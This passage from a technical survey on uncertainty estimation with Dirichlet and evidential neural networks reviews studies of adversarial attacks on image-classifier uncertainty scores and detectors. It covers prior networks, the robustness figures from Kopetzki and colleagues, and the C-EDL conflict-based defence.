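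Malinin and Gales then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. For the softmax network, the attack tried to swap the probabilities of the top two classes and keep the rest the same. For a prior network, it tried to do the same with the top two concentration parameters. A perfect swap changes the predicted class but leaves entropy, precision and mutual information unchanged, so none of these scores could detect it.

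The attack produced its target class almost every time on the softmax network. On the prior networks, it succeeded only 45% and 40% of the time and took many more steps, and detection AUROC fell by only about ten points. This result is the clearest evidence that a Dirichlet model can resist attacks better than softmax scores do. But it comes from one dataset, and the adversarially trained network had seen attacked images while the softmax network had not. Other attacks might also succeed where this one failed. Malinin and Gales concluded that adversarial attacks "are not a great security concern" with suitable uncertainty measures, but they called for tests with stronger attacks.

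### Attacks on the score itself

Two years later, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested four Dirichlet models more broadly. These were Sensoy and colleagues' evidential network, a posterior network, a reverse-KL prior network, and a network trained to reproduce an ensemble's predictions. The researchers used two image datasets and two tables of measurements, with both single-step attacks and projected gradient descent, which takes repeated steps while keeping the total change within a chosen radius. Their main uncertainty score was differential entropy. The figures below come from the paper's first version.

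They first repeated the usual attack, which is designed only to change the predicted class, and tested whether uncertainty could separate attacked CIFAR-10 images from the originals. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives an AUPR of 50%. The evidential network scored at most 48.4% across all radii. The best result for any model was 66.9%, from the posterior network at a radius of 0.2, but at a radius of 4 that network scored 31.2%. The lowest possible AUPR with equal numbers is about 30.7%, so the network assigned lower uncertainty to nearly every attacked image than to nearly every original. Pushing an image deep into the wrong class apparently produces a confident prediction as a side effect.

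They then attacked the uncertainty score directly, changing house numbers to make them look familiar to a CIFAR-10 classifier. These are the AUPRs for telling the two datasets apart, with only the house numbers under attack:

| Model | No attack | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior network | 81.8 | 60.5 | 40.7 | 23.3 | 21.8 | 18.1 |
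| Reverse-KL prior network | 54.4 | 40.7 | 30.7 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 15.4 |
| Ensemble distillation | 82.8 | 72.0 | 57.2 | 20.8 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Evidential network | 80.3 | 58.2 | 46.5 | 34.6 | 28.0 | 21.0 |

The values only make sense if the CIFAR-10 images are the positive class. With the full test sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 house numbers, guessing would score about 28%, and a reversed ranking would score 15.4%. Three of the four models were already worse than guessing at a radius of 0.5, and the evidential network was too at a radius of 1. Both radii are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 0.009.

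Attacks in the other direction, which made CIFAR-10 images look unfamiliar, worked just as well. An attacker could use them to overwhelm a system with false alarms.

On measurements from an electric motor, the posterior network's AUPR under attack fell from 74.5 to 32.1 at a radius of 0.5, then rose to 99.4 at a radius of 4. The rise shows that the search algorithm failed at large radii, because an attacker allowed a radius of 4 could still choose the change of size 0.5 that worked before. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that the network's density estimate may explain the recovery, but the high score at a radius of 4 does not show that the network was safe from an attacker allowed that radius.

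Kopetzki and colleagues also tried to defend the models by training them on attacked or noisy inputs. In the first version of the work, this tended to make a model robust on either familiar or unfamiliar inputs, but not both. In the version published in 2021, they report that adversarial training had only a minor effect, while a method based on median smoothing improved robustness significantly. Median smoothing scores many noisy copies of an input and takes the middle value, so a few misleading copies have little influence. However, the network has to run many times, which gives up the speed that makes Dirichlet models attractive.

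The study compares Dirichlet models only with one another, so we can't tell from it whether softmax scores would have done better or worse. It weakens the case for Malinin and Gales's optimism, since a prior network was among the models that failed. But the two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Malinin and Gales's attacker had a harder task. It had to change the class of a familiar image while preserving the network's uncertainty about it, rather than just make an unfamiliar image look familiar. Malinin and Gales had also trained their most robust network on attacks.

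### Looking for conflict between views

More recent defences work on trained evidential networks. In *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025) observe that an attack on an unfamiliar image can steadily raise its total evidence until the network accepts it. Their method, C-EDL, runs the network on several copies of each input, altered in ways that should not affect the label. If their evidence conflicts, the method lowers the total.

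It measures two kinds of conflict. The first is high when a single copy has strong evidence for competing classes. The second is how much the evidence for each class varies between copies, calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the class's concentration parameter by its mean and averaging over classes. A class with parameters of 10, 10 and 10 across three copies contributes 0 to the average, while one with 2, 10 and 18 contributes 0.65.

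Barker and colleagues report that C-EDL cut the detector's acceptance rate by up to about 55% for OOD inputs and up to about 90% for adversarial inputs, with little loss of accuracy or acceptance on familiar data. They tested gradient-based and gradient-free attacks at several strengths. C-EDL needs no retraining, but it must run the network once per copy of the input.

These results would be more convincing if the tests included an attacker who knows about the copies. Such an attacker could calculate the gradient through all the alterations and look for one change that raises the evidence for the same class in every copy. Conflict would then be low, so the method would reduce the evidence very little. Barker and colleagues' account of their method and main results describes no such attack, so it does not show that the adjusted score can withstand one. Earlier defences give reason for caution.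 *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes how researchers proposed using uncertainty to detect attacks, and how others then built attacks that caused wrong predictions while evading detection.

If a network's evidence is exponential, replacing its vacuity score with an energy score would not help against adversarial inputs. Vacuity is then a decreasing function of log-sum-exp, so their gradients point in opposite directions. A fast-gradient step that lowers vacuity therefore produces the same image as one that raises log-sum-exp. Any difference in robustness between the two approaches has to come from how the networks were trained.
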